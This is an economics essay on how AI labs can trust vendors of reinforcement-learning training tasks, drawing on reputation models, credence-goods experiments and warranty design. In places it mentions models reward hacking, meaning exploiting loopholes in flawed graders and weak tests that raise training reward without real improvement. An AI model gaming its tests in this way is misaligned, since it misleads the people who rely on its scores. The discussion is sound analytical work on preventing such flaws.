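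A buyer's chance of noticing a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. A cheap audit finds most tests that reject correct work, so a vendor that charges a high price for such tests runs a real risk of being caught. The same audit misses far more of the tests that accept wrong work. A high price is therefore better evidence that tests will accept correct work than that they will reject wrong work, even though labs care most about rejecting wrong work.

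A high price can also signal quality because it puts some buyers off. *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) points out that lost sales hurt a low-quality seller more when its goods cost less to make. At $1,600, a lost order costs the careful vendor in the example $600 in profit and the careless one $1,200, so the careful vendor can better afford to charge a price that some labs will refuse. As more buyers find out the quality for themselves, the good seller needs the signal less and can lower its price.

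Falling prices in the market for training tasks would be hard to interpret, because competition also lowers prices. Palazzolo writes in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that the start-ups seem to have no lasting advantage over their rivals. Under those conditions, prices could fall year after year without any lab learning which vendors are good.

Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, consider an older theory in which a seller stays honest because cheating would lose it a generous margin. The theory assumes that buyers know what good quality costs to produce. If they don't, a high price might reflect a large margin or just high costs. In Rasmusen and Perri's model, sellers that can produce good quality cheaply respond by spending money conspicuously to show that they can afford it.

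A lab would have trouble guessing a task vendor's costs, most of which are wages. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly pay that platforms advertise for the same kind of AI training work. On 4 December 2026, for roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In the category covering law, medicine and finance, Surge AI offered $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. At those rates, ten hours of expert work would cost $3,000 or $240. The category is broad and workers don't always get the advertised pay, but a lab can't infer much from a task's $2,000 price alone about how much work went into it.

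### Equal margins

Prices might also keep vendors honest if, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe, the seller earns the same profit on either option. A mechanic who earns $50 on either of two repairs has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Similarly, a task vendor could charge $600 for a lightly reviewed task that costs $400 to make, and $1,200 for a fully reviewed one that costs $1,000. It would earn $200 on each, so it would have no reason to talk a lab into a full review that a simple grader doesn't need.

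But the vendor could also charge for the full review and do only the light one, which would earn it $800. Equal margins don't prevent this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's result requires liability or verifiability, and a lab probably has neither. Even verifiability might not help much, judging by Dulleck and colleagues' experiment.

The result is more relevant to hourly contracts. Foody describes one arrangement where Mercor supplies experts and the customer organizes their work. At a fixed price per task, Mercor could gain by rushing a complicated grader. If it earns the same margin on every hour, it has no such incentive, but it might gain by letting the work drag on. The customer still has to judge whether the experts spent their hours well. Foody says Mercor now does only a little of this hourly work and most customers pay by the task.

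### What labs have paid

Most known prices are for single tasks or for copies of software. The blogger andersonbcdefg, in *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, gives the highest figures for copies of business software such as Linear, a project management tool.

| What the lab buys | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A single task, in most deals | $200–$2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| An especially complex coding task | $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
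| A task from Mercor | $50–$10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A high-quality copy of a product like Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of Linear or Salesforce | hundreds of thousands, sometimes millions | andersonbcdefg |

A copy of a website or program can serve many tasks, so its price can't be compared directly with the price of one task. If a lab uses a copy for 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500. At the higher price, most of the lab's spending may go toward making the software realistic, and the lab could easily pay for an excellent copy of Slack with poor graders.

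Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, but the difference probably has little to do with quality. A vendor that sells a task to one lab for $2,000 can't also sell it to five labs for $400 each, and the exclusive price roughly makes up for those lost sales. The lab gets secrecy for the higher price, but its tasks may be exactly the same as those in a non-exclusive deal.

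These figures allow a partial check of Mechanize's prediction, which came due in August 2026. Foody, speaking some time after June, gave $2,000 per task as an example of what a customer might pay for legal work. Some of Mercor's tasks cost far more, and the most demanding take a person up to a month. So labs pay thousands of dollars for some tasks, as Mechanize expected.

It is much less clear that labs pay $2,000 for most tasks. Foody's figure is at the top of the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave earlier, and Mercor also sells tasks for $50. Foody added that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such lab would spend $100 million a month, and two would spend more than Mercor's monthly revenue of about $167 million. Either few labs buy on that scale for long, or the typical price is well below $2,000.

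Mechanize also expected labs to shift from masses of low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on a subject. Mercor's growth suggests that labs still rely heavily on outside contractors, although the lawyers and engineers it hires are not low-paid. Foody's example rate was $150 an hour.

The ratio of spending on tasks to spending on computing varies widely, although Erdil and colleagues expected the two to rise in proportion. At $2,000 each, the 1,800 tasks in Mercor's GLM experiment would cost $3.6 million, about seven times the cost of the computing. Frontier labs seem to spend far less on tasks than on computing. Barber and Denain cite reports that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and that OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The comparison is rough because these are different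 companies and the $19 billion covers much more than reinforcement learning.

### Why prices don't show whether quality pays

If labs rewarded careful vendors, those vendors would charge more. Prices vary widely, but other differences between tasks could easily explain all of the variation, so it doesn't show that careful vendors charge more. For example, one task might take an accountant three hours and another might take an engineer a month.

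Asked how Mercor sets its prices, Foody mentioned the value of a model improvement to the customer and the cost of the experts' time. Ten hours at $150 an hour would cost Mercor $1,500, and the margin depends on how unusual and advanced the task is. He did discuss the accuracy of graders when asked about quality, and an accurate grader presumably takes more hours to build. But a customer who pays for ten hours doesn't necessarily get ten careful hours, and a task in a new subject can have a high margin even if its grader is bad.

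Prices also fall as tasks lose their novelty. *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup* predicts that prices will drop as the obvious websites to copy run out, more programmers and AI models start building copies, and free environments improve. Tasks also lose most of their value once models have learned the skill they teach. A sound task can therefore become almost worthless within a year, while a flawed one on a newly fashionable subject sells for thousands.

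A low price is just as hard to interpret. Kourabi and Patel note that an active market of vendors attracts investors, whose money can subsidize the labs' purchases. A start-up that sells below cost to win Anthropic as its first customer might be doing its most careful work, while another might charge the same price because it skips every review.

Nobody has published a comparison that shows whether sounder tasks cost more. It would need tasks of the same kind, difficulty and exclusivity from several vendors, all audited in the same way. Researchers have measured flaws in public collections, but those are free, and the tasks that labs pay for are private. A large lab could make the comparison with its own purchase records, though it would miss any flaws that its audit couldn't detect.

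Other markets have dealt with this by agreeing on grades. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) says that grain traders constantly disputed quality until the US Department of Agriculture introduced official grades and exchanges began to trade standard contracts. Buyers could then compare prices for the same grade of wheat. Anthropic seems to have taken a small step in this direction. Kourabi and Patel believe it requires vendors in most fields to use particular frameworks for running their tasks. This makes tasks from different vendors easier to install and compare, but the graders that score them can still vary in quality.

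Tasks would also be harder to grade than grain. A sack of wheat keeps its grade whoever buys it, but tasks would need regrading as models improved.

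## The vendor's incentive to cut corners

A vendor that skips its reviews saves money now and risks losing a customer later. In the running example, careful work costs $1,000 per task and careless work costs $400, so the vendor can save $600 on every task. Economists have worked out how much a seller must expect to earn from future sales to turn down such a saving.

### What it costs to keep a seller honest

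Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep sellers honest if no court enforced their promises. They assumed that sellers care only about money, and that if a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period and stops buying from it. At competitive prices, losing those buyers doesn't deter cheating, because the price only just covers the cost of good work and the seller would have made no profit on future sales. Buyers who realize this will pay only for the lowest quality, so nobody makes anything better.

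A seller has something to lose only if the price is higher than the cost of good work. The quality premium is the smallest margin above that cost that makes honest work more profitable than cutting corners. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated that if a seller can get away with poor work for one period, the premium equals the interest rate times the saving. If a dollar next quarter is worth 95 cents today, the quarterly interest rate is about 5.3% and the premium on a task is about $32, so a lab would have to pay $1,032.

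A permanent profit would normally attract new firms until it disappeared. In Shapiro's model this doesn't happen because buyers pay a newcomer only the price of poor work until it has proved itself. A new vendor would have to sell its first careful tasks for $400 and lose $600 on each. A premium of $32 per quarter from then on is worth about $600 today, which just repays the loss. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), describes the premium as compensation for investing in a reputation.

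Shapiro also found that a minimum quality standard lowers the premium, because it limits how much a dishonest seller can save. If a lab's checks at delivery force even a careless vendor to spend $700 per task, the saving falls to $300 and the premium halves. A cheap audit can therefore help a lab even when it finds no flaws, though it doesn't reduce the temptation to skimp on work the audit can't check.

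### When the lab finds out late or never

The $32 figure depends on the lab always catching poor work after one quarter. Shapiro considered buyers who take longer to notice poor work and, separately, buyers who sometimes fail to notice it at all. Training tasks can have both problems, so we extend Shapiro's model to combine them in the formula below.

Suppose a vendor sells a lab one batch of tasks per quarter at a fixed price, paid on delivery. The vendor either always works carefully or cuts corners until the lab catches it and stops buying. Let $m$ be the margin per task on careful work and $D$ the saving per task from cutting corners. Let $d$ be the value today of a dollar next quarter, $L$ the lag in quarters, and $q$ the chance that the lab detects a bad batch and attributes it to the vendor.

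A careful vendor earns $m$ per task every quarter. A dollar every quarter forever, starting now, is worth $1/(1-d)$ today, so the careful vendor's business is worth $m/(1-d)$ for each task in a batch.

A careless vendor earns more per task, $m + D$, but probably for a shorter time. Its first $L$ sales are safe because no flaw has had time to surface. It makes the next sale only if the lab missed the first bad batch, which has a probability of $1-q$. It makes the one after that only if the lab missed the first two, with a probability of $(1-q)^2$, and so on. A dollar on each of these sales is worth

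$$N = \frac{1-d^L}{1-d} + \frac{d^L(1-q)}{1-d(1-q)}$$

The first fraction covers the safe sales and the second covers the uncertain ones. Honesty pays if

$$\frac{m}{1-d} \geq (m+D)\,N$$

and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \geq D\left(\frac{1-d(1-q)}{q\,d^L} - 1\right)$$

With a lag of one quarter, this reduces to Shapiro's result for uncertain detection, which is the saving times the interest rate, divided by $q$. It reduces to his result for a lag when detection is certain. The table gives the margin a vendor needs when $D$ is $600 and $d$ is 0.95.

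| Chance that the lab catches a bad batch | After one quarter | After four quarters | After eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $32 | $137 | $304 |
| 50% | $63 | $173 | $350 |
| 25% | $126 | $247 | $440 |
| 5% | $632 | $836 | $1,164 |
| 1% | $3,158 | $3,783 | $4,781 |
| 0% | no margin is enough | no margin is enough | no margin is enough |

The chance of getting caught matters most. If the lab is certain to catch bad work, a price of $304 is enough to keep the vendor careful, even when the lab takes two years to notice. If the lab notices within a quarter but catches only one bad batch in a hundred, the price must be more than ten times as high. If the lab never catches bad work, paying more doesn't help, because a careless vendor also collects the higher price and never loses the customer.

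In the example, a sound task is worth $2,000 to the lab and costs $1,000 to make carefully, so the vendor's margin can't be more than $1,000. With a lag of four quarters, the vendor needs a larger margin than that to keep working carefully once the chance of detection falls below about 4%, so no price the lab would be willing to pay is high enough.

Nobody has measured $q$ for a real lab. It could easily be low, since a single spoiled run gives little evidence about any one of ten vendors. It is lower for tests that reward wrong work than for tests that reject correct work, so a vendor gains most by skipping the search for loopholes.

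A vendor also has less reason to stay honest if it may lose the customer anyway. This can happen for reasons unrelated to quality, as when several labs mostly stopped using Scale AI after its deal with Meta. If a vendor has about a 16% chance each quarter of losing the lab this way, $d$ falls from 0.95 to about 0.8. When the lab catches half of all bad batches after four quarters, the margin needed to keep the vendor honest rises from $173 to about $1,158. A young firm that may not exist in two years is therefore much harder to keep honest than an established one, even if its founders are no greedier.

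### Wrong accusations and other complications

The formula assumes that a lab never blames a careful vendor, which is too optimistic. Suppose the lab catches half of all bad batches after four quarters, but also wrongly drops a careful vendor after one batch in twenty. Careful work then does less to protect the vendor's future business, and the margin the vendor needs rises from $173 to about $376. If the lab blamed careful and careless vendors equally often, no margin would be enough.

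Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where customers judge quality imperfectly even after use. Good firms still end up with more customers, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. A lab can therefore judge quality quite poorly and still reward careful vendors, as long as it is dissatisfied with careless ones noticeably more often.

Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers share what they know, and noted that the premium rises if they don't. Suppose five labs buy the same training tasks, each has a 5% chance of catching the vendor, and any lab that catches it tells the others. If their chances are independent, there is about a 23% chance that at least one lab catches the vendor. With a lag of four quarters, the vendor needs a total margin of $263 from the five sales, or about $53 per sale. If it sells the tasks exclusively to one lab, it needs $836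 from that lab.

Klein and Leffler also ruled out the possibility of a firm cheating, closing and reopening under a new name. A start-up with fewer than 20 employees could probably do this more easily than a company with well-known products. But they also point out that a firm has more to lose if it has spent money on things it can't use or sell elsewhere. A vendor that has built an office suite to one lab's specifications loses most of that investment if the lab stops buying from it, whereas a firm that hires accountants by the hour can send them to another client.

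Professional pride weakens a vendor's incentive to cut corners. If a founder would give up $200 per task to avoid shipping careless work, the temptation falls from $600 to $400, and every dollar figure in the table falls by a third.

A vendor that mistakenly believes its reviews are thorough isn't weighing a saving against a risk, so its ignorance is a different problem from deliberate corner-cutting. A higher margin might pay for more reviewers, but the vendor still wouldn't know it needed them.

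The hope of being acquired could make a vendor either less careful or more careful. With a lag of four quarters, a vendor that delivers bad tasks in the year before a sale won't lose orders over them until after the sale. The founders could keep the savings, and the new owner would lose the customers. But an acquirer is largely paying for future orders, so founders who expect it to examine their graders or talk to their customers have a good reason to be careful. Mercor was already a customer of Deeptune when it bought the company, so it presumably knew more about Deeptune's work than an outside investor would.

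### Sellers in the laboratory

The theory assumes that sellers cheat whenever it pays. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in their experiment with 936 students, who traded in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to need a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points, or an expensive one, which cost 6. Only the seller knew which one the buyer needed. A treatment that solved the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. If a buyer refused to trade, both sides received 1.6 points.

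The researchers varied whether sellers were liable for solving the problem, whether buyers could verify the treatment, whether buyers could recognize sellers they had met before, and whether buyers could choose among sellers. This produced 16 versions of the market. The table shows six of them.

| Version of the market | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Share of possible gains achieved |
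|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | ruled out | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | ruled out | 75% | 84% |
| Reputation only | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition only | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |

Undertreatment is measured among buyers who needed the expensive treatment, and overcharging among those who needed only the cheap one.

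Verifiability made almost no difference. In theory it works if sellers set equal margins, but they did so only about 4% of the time. Even then, they often gave buyers an expensive treatment they didn't need.

The results for reputation give more reason to doubt the quality premium. When buyers could recognize sellers, they traded more and sellers overcharged less. But undertreatment didn't fall, even though sellers stood to lose business when buyers noticed poor treatment. In the markets without liability or reputation, buyers traded in 57% of rounds after a treatment that worked and in only 32% after one that failed.

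This was a hard test for reputation, however. In the version without competition, buyers and sellers were matched at random, so a cheated buyer's only recourse was to refuse to trade if matched with the same seller again. Everyone also knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, and the quality premium depends on trading having no fixed end. For these reasons, Dulleck and colleagues had predicted that reputation alone would have no effect.

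Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran found large benefits from reputation in a simpler market, where buyers always discovered poor quality. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because some cheating in their market stayed hidden. That fits the formula, in which the chance of detection matters most, but the experiments weren't designed to isolate the effect of detection.

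Some sellers were also more honest than the theory predicts. With no safeguards, 13 of the 48 sellers gave buyers the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although they could have earned more by cheating. Another 13 always provided the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. A market of task vendors could well contain both types, and the premium would then matter mainly for the firms in between.

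Students may not behave like people who sell for a living. The review *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a similar laboratory experiment in which professional car mechanics were more likely than other participants to provide unnecessary repairs, possibly because of habits learned at work.

### Taxis and garages

Field experiments avoid this problem by observing sellers who don't know they are being studied. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013) describes 348 taxi rides that five researchers took in Athens, posing as passengers on 16 routes. They traveled in groups of three, taking separate taxis between the same places at almost the same time. One passenger named the destination in Greek, another also said in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said what the second had said, but in English. Hidden GPS devices recorded the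 routes, so the researchers could work out the length of any detour and the correct fare.

The drivers had a strong financial incentive to cheat. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) explain in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* that even drivers who leased their taxis paid a fixed fee of about €35 per shift and kept all the fares. Athens had about 14,000 taxis, so a driver was very unlikely to see the same passenger again and had almost no future business to lose. According to the theory, only fear of complaints or fines should have kept him honest.

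The drivers cheated in ways they thought the passenger wouldn't notice. They took both passengers who claimed not to know the city on detours about twice as long as the local passenger's. Fare rules are the same throughout Greece, so only the English speaker seemed unlikely to know them. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in a survey of such experiments, report that drivers overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek speakers on 6%. When drivers overcharged, they added about 25% to the fare.

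Still, 77% of the foreigners paid the correct fare for the distance they traveled. If only future profit kept sellers honest, we would expect far more fraud.

For task vendors, the more useful finding is probably that the drivers responded to what they thought the passenger knew. The $q$ in the formula is the vendor's estimate of the lab's chance of catching it. A lab with excellent audits that vendors don't know about might get worse work than a lab with mediocre audits that vendors believe are strict.

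A later experiment, also in Athens, is relevant to researchers who buy tasks with their employer's money. In 400 taxi rides, all the passengers said they didn't know the city, and half also asked for a receipt and said their employer would pay. The drivers overcharged 37% of these passengers and 20% of the others. Quartz reports that fares were 7% higher when the employer was paying, and that the drivers mostly added false charges instead of taking longer routes. The comparison with labs is loose, since a researcher who buys bad tasks has to train a model on them and may have to explain the results.

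The prospect of repeat business may not stop a vendor from cutting corners. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in which an undercover customer took a car to garages, sometimes saying he was new in town and looking for a regular mechanic, and sometimes saying he was leaving. Garages that expected future business charged about 37% less for diagnosis on average, but their repairs were no better. The researcher attributed this to customers being able to see the fee more easily than the quality of the work. A task vendor could similarly compete for a lab's next order with discounts and fast delivery while doing no more to test its graders.

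Balafoutas and Kerschbamer found no consistent effect of reputation on fraud across the studies they reviewed. The evidence on competition was mixed. German garages cheated less where they had more competitors nearby, but the number of dentists in an area made no difference to how often Swiss dentists recommended unnecessary treatment.

One laboratory study in the review fairly directly supports the idea of a quality premium. Sellers who could build a reputation undertreated and overcharged buyers more when they competed on price than when the experimenters fixed the price. Competition had lowered prices, so a good reputation was worth less. If Anthropic wants many competing vendors in order to push prices down, as Kourabi and Patel believe, it may also be reducing the profit that gives vendors a reason to be careful. The saving could still be worthwhile if vendors' margins are well above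 what is needed to keep them careful.

### Is a lab like a taxi passenger?

The fear of losing future business should affect a task vendor more than it does an Athens taxi driver or a student in a 16-round game. Unlike a tourist, an AI lab places large orders every quarter, employs people who can read code and keeps a record of every attempt at a task. A specialist vendor may also have only one to three customers, so losing one could cost it a third of its revenue or more.

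Companies that trade with each other do seem to rely on this fear. Klein and Leffler cite a 1963 study by Macaulay, which found that firms rarely used formal contracts or legal threats and relied mostly on the possible loss of future orders to keep each other honest. Klein and Leffler call his evidence sketchy. Also, buyers of ordinary industrial goods can usually tell when a delivery is bad.

The lab's advantages help only if it can find the flaws. A passenger with a navigation app can see a detour as it happens, and a motorist whose car breaks down again the next day knows which garage to blame. A lab may see a slightly weaker model months later, after training it on tasks from a dozen vendors. The formula suggests that this weak signal can outweigh the lab's power as a customer. A vendor with a 1% chance of getting caught needs a margin of thousands of dollars per task, however much it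 values the lab's business.

Most of the experiments also concern expert diagnosis. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer leave out goods with hidden attributes, such as organic food, because the research questions and remedies differ. Flaws that nobody ever traces are closer to organic food than to a failed car repair. Reputation had weak effects in the experiments and may do even less against such flaws, because many of the cheated buyers in the experiments at least knew that their treatment hadn't worked.

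A high margin may also fail to motivate the contractors who write a vendor's tasks. A contractor hired for a few weeks has little future work with the vendor to lose, so he could be careless even if the margin is high enough to keep the vendor's managers honest.

A search found no public studies that measure deliberate corner-cutting by task vendors. The nearest evidence is complaints like those in Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, whose hosts list among labs' frustrations that vendors don't read models' attempts and lack subject experts. These complaints describe a lack of care, which may not be deliberate. A vendor that doesn't read attempts may be saving money on purpose, or it may be too inexperienced to know that it should read them.

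A large lab could test whether vendors cut corners by running its own version of the taxi experiment. It could order similar batches from many vendors, tell a random half of them that it would audit every task, and then audit all the batches in the same way. Vendors that merely lack skill should do equally badly in both groups. If the vendors not told about the audit delivered more flawed tasks, the difference would measure how much they had cut corners, at least for flaws the audit can find.

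## How a lab can trust a vendor: reputation, warranties and delayed payment

A lab may trust a vendor because of its track record or because of an enforceable promise. A track record suggests that the vendor works carefully and would lose orders if it stopped. A promise, such as a refund clause, entitles the lab to compensation if the work turns out badly. A lab can drop a vendor on suspicion alone, but it needs much stronger evidence to get its money back, because it has to convince the vendor, an arbitrator or a court that the tasks were at fault.

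Neither a vendor's reputation nor its warranty protects the lab from a flaw that nobody ever traces, because the vendor loses no orders and pays no refund. The two differ more in how well they protect the lab from flaws that surface late or that the lab blames on the wrong cause.

### What repeat purchases reveal

Suppose a lab thinks a new vendor is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the lab would complain about half of a careless vendor's batches and one in twenty of a careful vendor's, a single complaint raises the chance that the vendor is careless from 50% to 91%. If the vendor is careless, the lab needs about four batches on average to be 95% sure of it.

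Now suppose the lab often blames the wrong cause, so it complains about 30% of careless batches and 20% of careful ones. One complaint raises the chance that the vendor is careless to only 60%. Reaching 95% takes about 105 batches, or 26 years of quarterly orders.

A delay of four quarters before each verdict would add one year to either wait. The extra year is a problem in the first case, because the lab will have bought about eight batches before it is sure about the vendor, but it hardly matters in the second. Reputation can therefore work much better when signals are late than when they are misattributed.

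Noise also weakens the vendor's reason to work hard. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains this with Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns. In the model, nobody knows the seller's ability, including the seller, and buyers estimate it from results that also depend on effort and luck. The $n$-th result moves their estimate by a fraction

$$\frac{1}{k+n}$$

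of the difference between that result and what they expected. Here $k$ is the variance of luck divided by the variance of ability among sellers. If $k$ is 4, the first result moves the estimate by a fifth of the surprise and the twentieth by about 4%. If $k$ is 100, even the first result moves it by only 1%. The seller works hard only to influence the estimate, so it makes less effort when results are noisy and when buyers already feel sure about it.

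A lab therefore shouldn't stop checking a vendor because it has a long record of good work. In a related model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, which Wolitzky also covers, a firm with such a record could safely start putting in less effort. It keeps working hard only if buyers believe it may have changed without their noticing. Buyers can reasonably believe this of a data firm that hires new contractors for every project. Reputations can also be sold. Mailath and Samuelson found that incompetent newcomers may buy a firm with an excellent reputation and run it down, while competent ones tend to buy a firm with an average reputation and build it up.

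Labs mostly discover faulty graders when something goes wrong. Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn model a market in which buyers learn about quality only this way. In their model, firms with good reputations keep investing in quality because they have the most to lose, while firms with poor reputations stop. If the market for training tasks works the same way, a lab that wrongly blames a careful vendor might damage the vendor's reputation so badly that careful work is no longer profitable.

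### Repeat business at the garage

The undercover garage visits mentioned earlier come from Henry Schneider's 2012 field study, which used matched pairs of visits with a test car. The prospect of repeat business lowered the diagnosis fee but didn't improve the repairs. Garages often missed repairs the car needed and recommended others it didn't need, whether or not the customer might come back.

The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from repeat business. The mechanics also had only a stranger's word that he might return, whereas a vendor that sells to a lab every quarter risks losing an existing customer. But the stranger couldn't judge the repairs, and a lab often can't judge graders either.

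Reputation seems to affect sellers when customers can see the result they care about. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examines vehicle emission inspections in California, where drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms with high failure rates also attracted fewer customers. These strong incentives favour lenient inspectors over accurate ones.

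A lab could make the same mistake by ordering more from vendors whose tasks produce high training rewards. In Chuyifei Zhang's experiment, weak tests raised the training reward without improving the models. A vendor that knew the lab judged tasks this way would have good reason to leave its tests weak.

### When honest sellers behave badly

In the model in *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), the seller's wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade, whereas most theories of reputation assume that it improves behaviour or at least does no harm.

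A mechanic serves many motorists, each of whom comes once. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what his customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists can see which repairs he did but don't know which ones the cars needed. An honest mechanic replaces the engine in about half of the cars, so he will sometimes replace several in a row. After a long enough run of replacements, motorists conclude that he is probably bad and stop coming.

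Suppose he is one engine replacement away from this point, and the next car does need a new engine. The right repair is worth $200 to the customer and the wrong one costs her $300, and a good mechanic values these outcomes as if they were his own. If he replaces the engine, he gains $200 but never works again. If he does a useless tune-up, he loses $300 but proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. If he values each future customer at 95% of the one before, his future business is worth $3,800, so he does the tune-up.

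In general, he prefers the wrong repair if

$$\delta > \frac{u+w}{2u+w}$$

where $\delta$ is the value of the next customer relative to the present one, $u$ is the gain from the right repair and $w$ is the loss from the wrong one. With these figures, the threshold is about 0.71. A mechanic who cares more about the future is therefore more likely to do the wrong thing.

The motorist can work this out too, so she won't hire a mechanic who will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs. He therefore loses his customers one engine replacement sooner. That gives him the same reason to avoid the replacement before it, and the argument repeats back to the first customer. Wolitzky shows that a patient mechanic never gets any work, even if bad mechanics are very rare. This version of the result assumes that motorists would always hire a mechanic they knew to be good.

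In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) found that the most important conditions for reputation to do harm are that customers are free to stay away and that everything the seller could do to attract them carries some risk of looking bad. The problem remains if customers also learn whether the repairs worked, unless that information is perfectly accurate. It disappears if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic always does the right repair regardless of how it looks.

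A vendor of training tasks might face a similar choice, though this is conjecture. A model will fail every attempt at a task that is broken, but also at one that is too hard for it. In the public SWE-Gym collection, most of the tasks that a small model never solved were broken, so a lab would have some reason to distrust a vendor that delivered many unsolved tasks. A vendor with a sound but very hard task might leave it out of the batch, or add hints until a model could pass it a third of the time. The vendor's record would look better, but the lab would lose a task that could have taught a stronger model something. One person Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a mix of pass rates that included some tasks at 0%, so at least some buyers want tasks that initially look broken.

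Another conjecture is that the same pressure could discourage vendors from reporting flaws they find after delivery. A lab that receives ten such reports may not know whether the vendor writes poor tasks or has unusually good reviewers. A vendor that expects the lab to assume its tasks are poor might not report the flaws.

The effect is probably weaker for labs and vendors than in the model. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses are avoidable when all parties care about the long run. A motorist who visits once gains nothing from testing a mechanic they distrust, but a lab that buys every quarter can accept a few odd-looking tasks to learn more about the vendor. The vendor can also show that a hard task is possible by having someone solve it blind.

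Some vendors, however, apparently have an incentive to make tasks look hard, whether or not the tasks are sound. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai, a blogger who offers to assess vendors' data, describes large data firms that sell both evaluations and the tasks for improving on them. If a leading model already does well on an evaluation, these firms make the evaluation harder so that there still seems to be plenty to learn.

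### Replacing faulty tasks

Under a replacement clause, the vendor must repair or replace any task the lab proves to be faulty. The lab can prove a fault with a correct solution that the grader rejects or a wrong one that it accepts. Either side can run this test without training a model, so the lab's training recipe usually doesn't matter. One exception is software that fails only under heavy use, such as Auriel W's busy sales database, where the contract would need to state how many attempts the environment must support at once.

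The parties can still disagree about whether a solution is wrong or merely different. Careful audits of the same public benchmark found error rates that differed by a factor of almost fifty, so the contract should name a method or a person to settle such disputes.

A time limit on claims creates a bigger problem. Ordinary service contracts can have short limits, such as the 30 days after completion that the IT services firm CAI gives clients to report a problem in writing (CAI's *Warranty Statement*). CAI then redoes the work or, if it can't correct the problem with reasonable effort, refunds the fees for that work. If a lab bought tasks on these terms and first trained on them in the second month, it would have no claim for anything it discovered during training. Even a one-year limit would not cover a loophole that only next year's model can find.

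A replacement clause may also cost a careless vendor less than it saved by skipping review. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, skipping three rounds of review saved the vendor $150,000 and left about 262 more flawed tasks. If each replacement costs the vendor $1,000, the clause cancels that saving only if the lab finds at least 57% of those flaws in time. If the lab finds 20%, each replacement would have to cost the vendor about $2,860 to cancel the saving.

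A replacement task also doesn't make up for the lab's whole loss, because the lab has already spent computing on the flawed one and the model has already learned from it. A vendor that had to pay for those losses would take more care, but it would also want to know how the lab had used the task.

### Guaranteeing a better model

A lab might prefer a warranty on the result it ultimately wants, for example that training on the batch will raise its model's held-out score by three points. To claim under this warranty, the lab has to prove that the score rose by less than promised and that it used the tasks sensibly. The vendor can reply that the learning rate was too high, that another vendor's tasks interfered, or that the run was unlucky. Because the lab chooses the recipe and reports the score, the vendor would be insuring something it can neither control nor observe, which is the double moral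 hazard that makes full warranties inefficient.

The warranty does not cover flaws that appear after the final score has been measured, or flaws that reduce a batch's gain but leave it at or above the promised level. If the vendor promised a gain of three points, and the flawed tasks raised the score by four when sound ones would have raised it by seven, the vendor has still kept its promise.

*AI Deliverables and Liability* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes a similar conflict over work that vendors produce with AI. Customers increasingly ask for measurable accuracy standards and meaningful remedies, while vendors avoid guaranteeing outcomes and want exceptions for misuse and for changes the customer makes. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, suggests that the vendor should bear the risks of producing the work and the customer the risks of how it uses it. For training tasks, this would make the vendor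 responsible for the grader and the lab for the training recipe. Reward hacking often needs both a loophole and a recipe that lets the hack spread. The parties could avoid arguing about the spread by holding the vendor responsible only for the loophole.

The lab and vendor could also agree on a standard test, so that the result doesn't depend on the lab's own recipe. The contract would specify a small open model, a recipe, a benchmark and a number of runs, and a neutral firm would carry out the runs. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, about eight runs give an 80% chance of detecting that a batch falls one point short. At the earlier estimate of about $100 per run on a small model, this would cost less than $1,000.

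Some vendors already train a model on their own tasks, which shows that the tasks can teach a model something. Huzzle Labs advertises an 8-billion-parameter model that it trained entirely on its own environments and that scores 57.0 on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. seanzcai recommends this kind of training as a way for vendors to check their data before delivery. But the vendor chooses the model, the training recipe and the result to publish, and a demonstration doesn't entitle a customer to a refund if the customer's own training run goes badly.

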